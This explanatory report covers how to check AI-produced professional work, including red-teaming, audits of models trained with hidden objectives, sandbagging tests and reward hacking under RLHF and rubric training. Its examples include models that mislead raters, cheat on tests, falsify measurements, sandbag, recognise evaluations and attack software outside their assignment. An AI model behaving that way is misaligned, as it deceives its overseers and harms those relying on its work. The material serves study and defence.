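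If both errors in the pump report come from the same weakness, the independent reviewer misses both 4% of the time and the similar reviewer misses both 52% of the time. If the committee starts out 50% confident that the report is sound, a pass from the independent reviewer raises its confidence to 96%, while a pass from the similar reviewer raises it to only 66%.

A fair test of the similar reviewer needs real mistakes from the author system's earlier reports. If the firm used errors that people had planted, it might well find a miss rate of 20% and conclude that the reviewer was excellent. The 60% miss rate would show up only on errors that the author system had made by itself.

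### Why ten approvals may be worth no more than one

Shared errors also affect how much confidence several pieces of evidence should give together. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan to have AI systems do *alignment* research, which aims to ensure that advanced AI does what people intend. Someone must then combine the many results into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no single result is.

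In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

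Such connections can come from the AI systems that did the research, from biases that human reviewers share, or from methods that the papers have in common. Some are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. Connections among three or more papers can exist even when no two are correlated, and a new model can change the pattern suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods such as debate don't solve the problem, because these methods break a question into parts and rely on the answers being easy to put back together.

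Asking an AI system to select the few most important papers would leave fewer connections to check, but the check would then depend on the system's selection. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, which helps with the connections they know about.

One can avoid estimating the correlations by assuming the worst case. If each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading can't exceed 20%, however correlated they are. This assumption is safe, but it ignores any extra evidence that ten papers provide over one.

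A better reply, at least for ordinary work, is to measure all the checks together. The firm can run old reports with known errors through all its checks and count the errors that none of them catch. That count reflects every correlation between the checks, known or unknown, so nobody has to model them. If 52 of 100 errors get past two AI reviewers, the firm knows the second one added little, even if it doesn't know why.

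This works only if new errors resemble old ones and the firm eventually learns which reports were wrong. Both conditions are plausible for an investment firm that orders many reports. They are much harder to meet in the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a developer can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out whether the assessment was right. Their argument therefore holds for one-off decisions about unprecedented systems but is much weaker for work whose results people can later observe.

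### Which second check helps most?

The table extends the earlier example, in which the first AI reviewer missed 60 of 100 errors, 50 of them in its shared blind spots. It compares the remedies by how many errors would remain after one more check. The calculation assumes that a different model shares half of those blind spots, that errors are spread evenly over the claims, and that people catch 44% of the errors they look at, as the experts did in the study by Dong and colleagues.

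| Second check | Errors left out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the same AI reviewer | 52 |
| A different model | 32 |
| Exact checks on 30 of every 80 claims | 38 |
| People who examine every claim | 34 |
| People who examine a random fifth of the claims | 55 |

The different model does well here because it is assumed to share only half of the blind spots. The firm can test this by giving both models the same old reports and comparing which errors they miss. If they miss the same errors, the second model adds nothing as a reviewer, even if it comes from a different company.

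Exact checks, such as spreadsheet calculations, don't share a language model's blind spots. But if a model similar to the one being checked writes the formulas, its misreadings can get into the check. Eigner and colleagues caution that it is only a design assumption that tools trusted for different reasons fail in different cases, because even programs that people wrote independently have failed in the same cases. Exact checks may also remove fewer errors than the table suggests, because they probably cover the claims that AI systems rarely get wrong.

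Experts who miss more than half of the errors can be more useful than another copy of a fast AI reviewer, provided they miss different errors than the AI reviewer does. If they check only a sample of the claims the AI reviewer has approved, they remove few errors, but the firm can use their findings to estimate how many errors the AI reviewer lets through, after adjusting for the experts' own catch rate. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating this way, against known answers, for each pairing of a model with an AI judge. The firm would have to repeat the calibration whenever either model changed.

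## What can red-teaming find, and what can it miss?

The checks described so far examine work the system has already done. A red team (the name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy) gives the system new assignments that it seems likely to fail. The aim is to find the worst cases rather than to estimate how good the typical report is, as a spot check does.

Suppose the system gets the expiry year wrong for 20% of patents that one company has bought from another. If such a patent matters in 2% of the firm's reports, the fault affects 0.4% of reports, and the firm would have to check 250 random reports in full to expect to find it once. A patent attorney who suspects the weakness can write ten test tasks about bought patents and have an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But she can't turn her results into an error rate for ordinary reports. She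 would see about two failures in ten tasks, although only one ordinary report in 250 has this fault.

OpenAI has asked outside specialists to red-team its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built tests to detect this.

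### Planning an exercise for the pump report

Ahmad and colleagues describe four steps for red-teaming. The organiser chooses testers to suit the open questions about the system, decides which version they will test, gives them instructions and a format for their findings, and turns the findings into repeatable tests. The investment firm could do the same, but it should pay special attention to tasks where fields overlap.

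It would start by listing the five fields and the ten pairs they form. For each pair, two specialists pick something that one part of the report takes from the other and design an assignment in which that link is likely to break:

| Fields | Difficult case | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and accounting | A late document in the files shortens the main patent's life | The forecast still uses the old year |
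| Clinical evidence and engineering | The trial and the drawings describe different versions of the pump | The report applies the trial's results to the pump on sale without comment |
| Regulation and accounting | The regulator has asked for another trial | The report still treats development costs as an asset and doesn't mention the doubt about approval |
| Engineering and regulation | The company's log calls a change to the dosing software "minor" | The report repeats this without asking whether the change needs approval |

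Someone from outside the five fields should also read the list and look for gaps, such as the security of the wireless connection.

Testers have to know both the right answer and how to make the system miss it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder, because judging a more capable model's output takes more knowledge. For both medicine and law, they suggest asking whether the model is overconfident and whether it invents citations. A good way to write a test case is to take a real assignment and change one detail, such as the expiry date of a patent. If the system handles the original correctly but fails the altered version, the change probably caused the failure.

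Everyone should agree on what counts as failure before testing begins, because people and AI systems looking for flaws will find plenty. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to look for flaws in simulated laboratories. It claimed to find 39, of which 13 were real, 11 were acceptable limits of a simulation and 15 were false alarms. The real ones were minor, and none affected a key decision. Counting all 39 as failures would have made the simulations look much worse than they were.

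For each finding, OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt and the response, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. The firm should also record the model's version and how many attempts failed, since a mistake that happens in one attempt out of twenty should be handled differently from one that happens every time. A second specialist can then grade the finding without seeing the first specialist's rating.

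The firm usually can't retrain the model, but it can change the instructions, add an exact check or give that part of the work to a person. It should then repeat the old cases and try new ones written by someone who doesn't know how the firm fixed the problem. An instruction to look up every patent the company bought in the register might fix all ten of the attorney's cases and still fail for a patent the company only licenses. AI can help write more cases. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand the red team's prompts into a larger automatic test.

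### What government testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, in part by red-teaming the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with something dangerous. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red team needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system it tested was still vulnerable. More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Institute shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

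The number of hours testers need to find a flaw is more informative than the number of flaws they find, because a long list may only mean that they spent a long time looking. The hours still depend on how good the testers are. The figures also cover only people deliberately trying to misuse a model, so the committee can't use them to estimate how long a patent attorney would need to find an honest mistake.

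Developers' own reports often leave out information readers need to interpret them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. The review found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of tests.

### Hiding a fault to see who finds it

A red team's list of findings doesn't show what share of the system's flaws the team found. One way to measure this is to plant a fault in a system and ask a team that doesn't know about it to investigate. This resembles planting errors in documents to test reviewers, except that the team has to work out which assignments will reveal the fault.

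Marks and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the *reward model*, the program that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal this. Teams that didn't know the objective then studied the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. Only one team lacked access, so its failure could also have been bad luck. But the investment firm would be in a similar position to that team, since suppliers rarely let customers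 see their training data.

People can attempt such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic therefore gave the same test to AI auditors. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent auditors would succeed. Another AI auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

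Results were much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately performed below their ability) on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. In another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

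Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues caution that their experiment was too small to estimate a detection rate.

Anthropic had more success when it tested its own audit on models that didn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the company trained three versions of Claude to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 different instructions. A researcher who normally does such audits then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

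The AI auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence didn't show up in the average scores because even the harmless versions behaved badly fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A firm that red-teams a system should do the same, since three disastrous reports among 2,000 would barely change an average score.

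### How much does the choice of fault matter?

Sheshadri and colleagues used several training methods to build 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts.

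The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and 22.2% on models that learned it from examples and were then trained more strictly not to confess. On these harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that had practised only on the easier models would therefore be too confident when auditing the harder ones.

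Some planted faults may also fail to appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their supposed behaviour, meaning that it appeared in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it. That standard is strict, but a firm should still confirm that a planted fault occurs before blaming a red team for missing it.

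*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary professional work. Liu and Yang trained models on data from a real trial to predict death or disability after a stroke, and planted one error in each of 24 copies. For example, a copy might underestimate the risk for one group of patients, or treat a known danger as protective. GPT-6 Astra had access only to the models' predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted errors. It audited each copy three times and found the error in 69 of 72 audits.

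The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 errors found, and repeating the audit did not help find the one it missed. A program written for the task found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of error to look for.

Astra also reported about eleven other problems per audit. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of its reports to fail a check against the model, but 60% did. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, while about 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't there. The share of bad reports was therefore about 15% or 60%, depending on whether reports of trivial flaws count as bad.

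These errors were probably easier to find than most faults in a system that writes reports. Astra could get thousands of predictions from a model in seconds, whereas each test of the pump-report system produces a long document that someone has to read. The firm could run its own version of the exercise by secretly instructing one copy of the system to accept every company's account of its recalls and leaving another copy unchanged. If the red team raises the same objections to both copies, it hasn't found the planted fault.

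### Estimating how many flaws remain

A firm can also estimate what its testers missed without planting anything, by having two teams test the system separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The first team found ten of the second team's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all flaws, its 20 flaws imply a total of 30. In general,

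estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws found by both.

The two teams know of 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. Biologists use this method, known as *capture–recapture*, to count animals, and software engineers have long used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. The fewer flaws the teams have in common, the more probably remain:

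| Flaws found by both teams | Different flaws known | Estimated total | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| 1 | 34 | 300 | 266 |
| 0 | 35 | No estimate | Unknown |

When reviewers' findings overlap little, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes the estimate enormously. *Context Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which two reviews of AI-assisted work had no findings in common, so the possible range was extremely wide. More reviewers help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says a suitable estimate needs at least four.

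The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, the estimate is too low. Suppose the system has 12 obvious flaws and 60 subtle ones. The first team finds 11 obvious flaws and nine subtle ones, and the second finds ten and five. If the teams work independently, their lists should have about nine obvious flaws (11 × 10/12) and one subtle one (9 × 5/60) in common. The totals are the same as before, 20 and 15 with ten in common, so the formula again gives 30. But the system has 72 flaws, so 47 remain unfound, not the five that the formula implies. The estimate is low because both teams found most of the obvious flaws, and that overlap made their searches look more thorough than they were.

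*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares several versions of the estimate that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. Even these can't count flaws that no tester could have found. If nobody on either team understands wireless security, for example, flaws in that field won't affect the overlap between the teams' findings. The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests mostly accounting and the other mostly engineering, they will have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Both teams should therefore cover the same fields, and they shouldn't share findings until they have finished.

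The firm may care more about how often undiscovered flaws will affect its reports than about how many remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this from flaws that have appeared exactly once. If the firm checks 50 ordinary reports thoroughly and six types of error each appear in only one of them, the chance that the next report contains a new type is at most about 6/50, or 12%. In simulations where the true chance was known, the method overestimated it slightly on average, in one case giving 29.3% when the true figure was 27.7%. Like spot checks, the method works only with a random sample of ordinary reports.

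### What if the red team finds nothing?

A clean result is reassuring only if the red team would probably have found a serious fault and would probably have passed a sound system. Kaur illustrates this with two imaginary campaigns. Both report a serious fault in 90% of faulty systems, but the first also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound systems, and the second on 85%. If the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is seriously faulty, a clean result from the first campaign lowers this to 10%. A clean result from the second lowers it only to 40%, because that campaign passes just 15% of sound systems.

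To measure both rates, the firm needs some systems it knows to be faulty and some it knows to be acceptable. It might use an older model whose mistakes it has documented. Testing the team on a few systems gives only rough estimates, but if the team can't find a fault the firm already knows about, the firm shouldn't be reassured when the team finds none in a new system.

The number of questions asked can also overstate how much testing a team has done. An expert may ask a hundred questions, each based on the previous answer. Kaur counts this as one trial, because a wrong idea at the start could have spoiled all hundred. Another trial needs a new tester who starts from the beginning.

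### Gaps in coverage, artificial tests and new versions

Five fields and the ten pairs among them make 15 areas to test. If the firm can run 90 cases, each area gets six, and testers have a 26% chance of missing a flaw that appears in 20% of an area's cases. A report that covers ten fields has 55 areas, so the same 90 cases leave one or two per area, and the chance of missing such a flaw rises to at least 64%. The firm probably can't test every area equally well, but it can record who tested each area and with how many cases. Then, if the entry for patents and regulation is empty, the committee will know not to treat the absence of findings there as good news.

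Tests can also differ from real work in ways that change a model's behaviour, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested, which the next section discusses. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often test conversations seemed more realistic than real ones. Giving the AI auditor genuine instructions, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Models didn't cheat significantly more or less often, so the artificial tests may not have been misleading in this case. The investment firm can make its tests more realistic by using files from its old deals and altering only the difficult detail.

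Findings also go out of date when the model changes. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* (attacks on software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Anyone relying on tests of the earlier models would have underestimated the risk. The firm should rerun its saved cases whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the name stays the same. These cases can show whether old faults have returned, but the firm needs new cases to find faults that the update introduced.

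## How can gaming be told apart from honest error?

When a reviewer or a red team finds a wrong figure in the pump report, the committee knows what is wrong but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the system misread a document, clearer files or a specialist's help may prevent the same mistake. If training has taught the system to satisfy checks, clearer files won't help, and the committee has to reconsider everything that passed, because a clean spot check is much weaker evidence if the system took care only where it expected someone to look.

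### Four explanations for one wrong year

Say the report gives 2034 as the year the main patent expires and cites the patent register, but the register says 2031. At least four things could have happened:

| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The system opened the register and misread the entry | Similar mistakes are equally common whether or not the system expects a check |
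| Learned gaming | Training rewarded figures that come with a source, so the system cited the register without opening it | The fault changes when the check changes |
| Deliberate deception | The system found 2031 but reported 2034, which makes the purchase look better | The correct year appears in its working, or it tried to hide something |
| Sandbagging | The system could have read the register correctly but performed below its ability on purpose | It does much better on the same task under other conditions |

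The wrong year looks the same in all four cases, and neither a confident tone nor a repeated answer distinguishes them. The system's own explanation is weak evidence too, because a system that writes convincing reports can also make up a believable excuse.

A system can learn to game a check without planning to. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the system can end up citing sources it never opened without any sign in its working of a decision to cheat. This is deception only if the system had the right answer when it gave the wrong one, which is often impossible to find out. It is easier to test whether the system's behaviour depends on the check.

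### How approval can reward a convincing mistake

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The trouble is that people can only rate how good an answer looks to them. If a share *c* of the answers is correct, and raters accept a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

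approval = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

Training can raise approval by raising the share of answers that are correct (*c*), which is the intended result, or by raising the share of wrong answers that raters accept (*f*). If half the answers are correct and raters accept 80% of those, raising *f* from 41% to 65% lifts approval from 60.5% to 72.5% while *c* stays at 50%.

Those two values of *f* come from an experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models this way and had people judge answers the models gave before and after the training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, which they could consult. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run it on their own test cases. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced the answer.

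| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Reviewers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first case, the student reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

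The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent and came with more plausible invented evidence. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Such contradictions had helped the lay people in the study by Recchia and colleagues, so this training may remove some of the clues that non-experts rely on.

Nobody had set out to produce misleading answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the experiment covers only two tasks, models with about seven billion parameters, and reviewers with little time, so its percentages don't describe current systems or a patent attorney who has an afternoon to check an answer.

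A detector that reads a model's internal activity scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, it did little better than guessing. A method that finds deliberately trained deception may therefore miss gaming that developed without anyone intending it.

### Rubrics that reward worse answers

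Most professional work has no exact answer to train on, so developers have turned to rubrics. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of them:

reward = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways that rubric-based training can go wrong in medicine and science. One is that the judge gives credit by mistake. They trained a model against a weak AI judge and had three stronger judges check each criterion for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The three judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical training and 65% by the end. When the model was trained against a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.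 A common mistake was to give full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, as if a rubric asked for the patent's expiry year and the register entry, and the judge accepted the year alone.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model given medical training with the better judge on 85.8% of questions, but when it graded without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, while less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement.

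*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal in medical advice. Training raised a small model's score on the type of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

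Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to adding up the points. When points are added up, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. For example, a rubric for the pump report might have ten criteria of equal weight, five on regulation and five on accounting. A report that meets all five on regulation, including the mention of a recall, but none on accounting scores 50%. Another that omits the recall but meets the other four on regulation and three on accounting scores 70%. If a group of criteria counts only when the report meets every one of them, the first report still scores 50% and the second scores zero.

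Grouping the medical criteria like this, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost quality. Adding a condition to each group that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, brought the physicians' score to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up points is probably a real cause but not the only one. (The untrained model's score is a flattering baseline, since its cautious answers failed most of the detailed requirements.)

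A firm can check its own rubric for this weakness without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small edits to 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The investment firm could take a good report from its files, delete the paragraph about the recall and grade it again. If the score hardly changes, the rubric would also reward a system that never mentioned recalls.

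These studies used small models, with AI judges in place of the physicians. The damage also depended on the kind of work. In writing, AI judges that saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model. The studies show that rubric training can make professional answers worse while raising their scores, but not how often this happens in the large models that firms buy.

### One model with three time horizons

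GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, mentioned earlier, shows how far gaming can distort a measure of ability. In June, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for the model, depending on how it scored the attempts to cheat:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
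| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The figure that counts cheating as failure is the most relevant to a customer, because gamed work is no use to the committee. But it may be too low for assessing how dangerous a model could be, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly.

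METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task disallows. It suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often this happens, so some apparent cheating could be an honest misunderstanding of what the task allowed. Repeating the task with an explicit prohibition would show which it was. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assignment in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. It says the instructions clearly denied the model internet access in some of these cases, so vague wording can't explain those.

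An AI system can also game a check to learn how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

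### Changing the check while the task stays the same

The most direct way to detect gaming is to change what the system expects or what the reviewer looks at, and see whether the quality of its work changes.

To check for gaming, the firm can write 40 criteria for a pump report, include 20 chosen at random in the instructions, and keep the others secret. The system will probably do better on the criteria it has seen, but that isn't gaming, because instructions are supposed to help. If it does worse on the secret criteria than it does when given no list at all, that is a warning sign, because it suggests the system shifted effort to the listed criteria from the rest of the work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea during training by hiding a random selection of criteria at each step, so that one fixed template is less likely to satisfy them all.

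One test is to have an expert judge whether the work is good without seeing the rubric or knowing which system wrote which report. If rubric scores rise from one version to the next while the expert's verdicts get worse, the extra points probably don't reflect better work. AI judges are a poor substitute for the expert. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric, and one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs while the other preferred it in 90.3%. Human experts can also be fooled, so they need the sources and enough time to read them.

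The firm can test for gaming by giving the system the same assignment twice, once saying that reviewers will confirm that every figure has a source and once saying that they will read the sources. Reviewers then read the sources in both reports. If unsupported figures are much more common in the first report, and this happens again on other assignments, the system has responded to the check. Honest misreadings should be about equally common in both. In a programming example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's faulty program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's, so the reviewer was more likely to approve the worse program.

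A log of the files a system opened can show whether the system looked at the register. If it did, a misreading becomes more plausible. If it didn't, the citation is unsupported, though the system may have taken the year from an old summary in good faith. The log would be strong evidence of deception if it showed that the system had written down 2031, changed it to 2034 without a reason and deleted its notes.

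Researchers can test such methods where they already know what gaming to expect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a training environment with biases deliberately built into its AI grader, so that researchers can study known kinds of gaming. In rubric training, these include flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length.

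### Were the unchecked parts worse?

If the system takes more care where it expects a check, its errors should be more common elsewhere. To test this, the firm can take 200 claims from many reports, tell the system that reviewers will check 100 of them, and then have reviewers check all 200 equally carefully. Finding two errors in the 100 claims that the system expected them to check, and 12 in the other 100, would fit this pattern.

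The error rate over all 200 claims is 7%. If the expected check made no difference, the gap between two groups of 100 would typically vary by

√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap of ten points is 2.8 times as large. By the usual test for comparing two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.006). An exact test, which is safer with so few errors, gives about 1%. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation.

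This doesn't yet show gaming, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. If one group is sums, which the system expects reviewers to check, and the other is legal interpretations, which it doesn't, even an honest system could easily make two errors in the first and 12 in the second. The firm has to choose at random which claims it announces as checked, preferably within each field, so that difficulty, length and subject differ between the groups only by chance. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a claim belongs to, or they might look harder for errors in the unannounced claims.

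As with spot checks, the errors must also be reasonably independent. If all 12 come from one table that the system misread, the calculation greatly exaggerates the evidence, so counting each source of error once is safer.

With random assignment and independent errors, a gap this large would show that expecting a check improved the work. That fits the definition of gaming, because the committee wants every claim to be right, not only those announced for checking. It wouldn't show deception, though. A busy human who was told that certain claims would be checked might also assume that those claims mattered most. The firm can reduce this ambiguity by telling the system that all the claims matter equally.

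Finding no gap doesn't rule out gaming. If the true error rates were 2% and 6%, comparing 100 claims from each group would give *p* below 0.05 less than a third of the time, so a firm that wants to detect moderate gaming needs many more claims. The method also can't detect gaming that affects both groups equally, such as inventing sources whether or not anyone will read them.

### What if the system recognises the test?

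All of these comparisons assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in real work. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published results with OpenAI that cast doubt on this. They had trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions then fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

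How often models recognise tests depends on the model, the test and the method of measurement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), however, 11 of the 15 models showed signs of treating the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested.

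Most such figures count only cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. When researchers ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test or real use, leading models answer much better than chance. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still be able to recognise a test, and frequent mentions don't prove that its behaviour changed.

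Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports one group's finding that writing that they recognised a test had little effect on the results of openly available models. Another group found that doing so made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests, and the work on covert actions found that reasoning about being tested reduced those actions. The survey also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. If that holds generally, recognising a test should affect behaviour less in an ordinary accounting task than in a scenario that tempts a model to break rules.

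The size of the distortion depends on how many tests the model recognises. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, recognising 20% of tests lowers the measured rate only to 8%, while recognising 90% lowers it to 1%. The firm can limit the problem by building tests from its old deals and by examining ordinary work without announcing it as a test.

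### Sandbagging and lack of ability

A system that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it to appear less capable. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this in artificial scenarios where a good result would have led to the removal of its abilities. In some scenarios, GPT-5 also submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. These tests show that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it does so when working on a customer's accounts.

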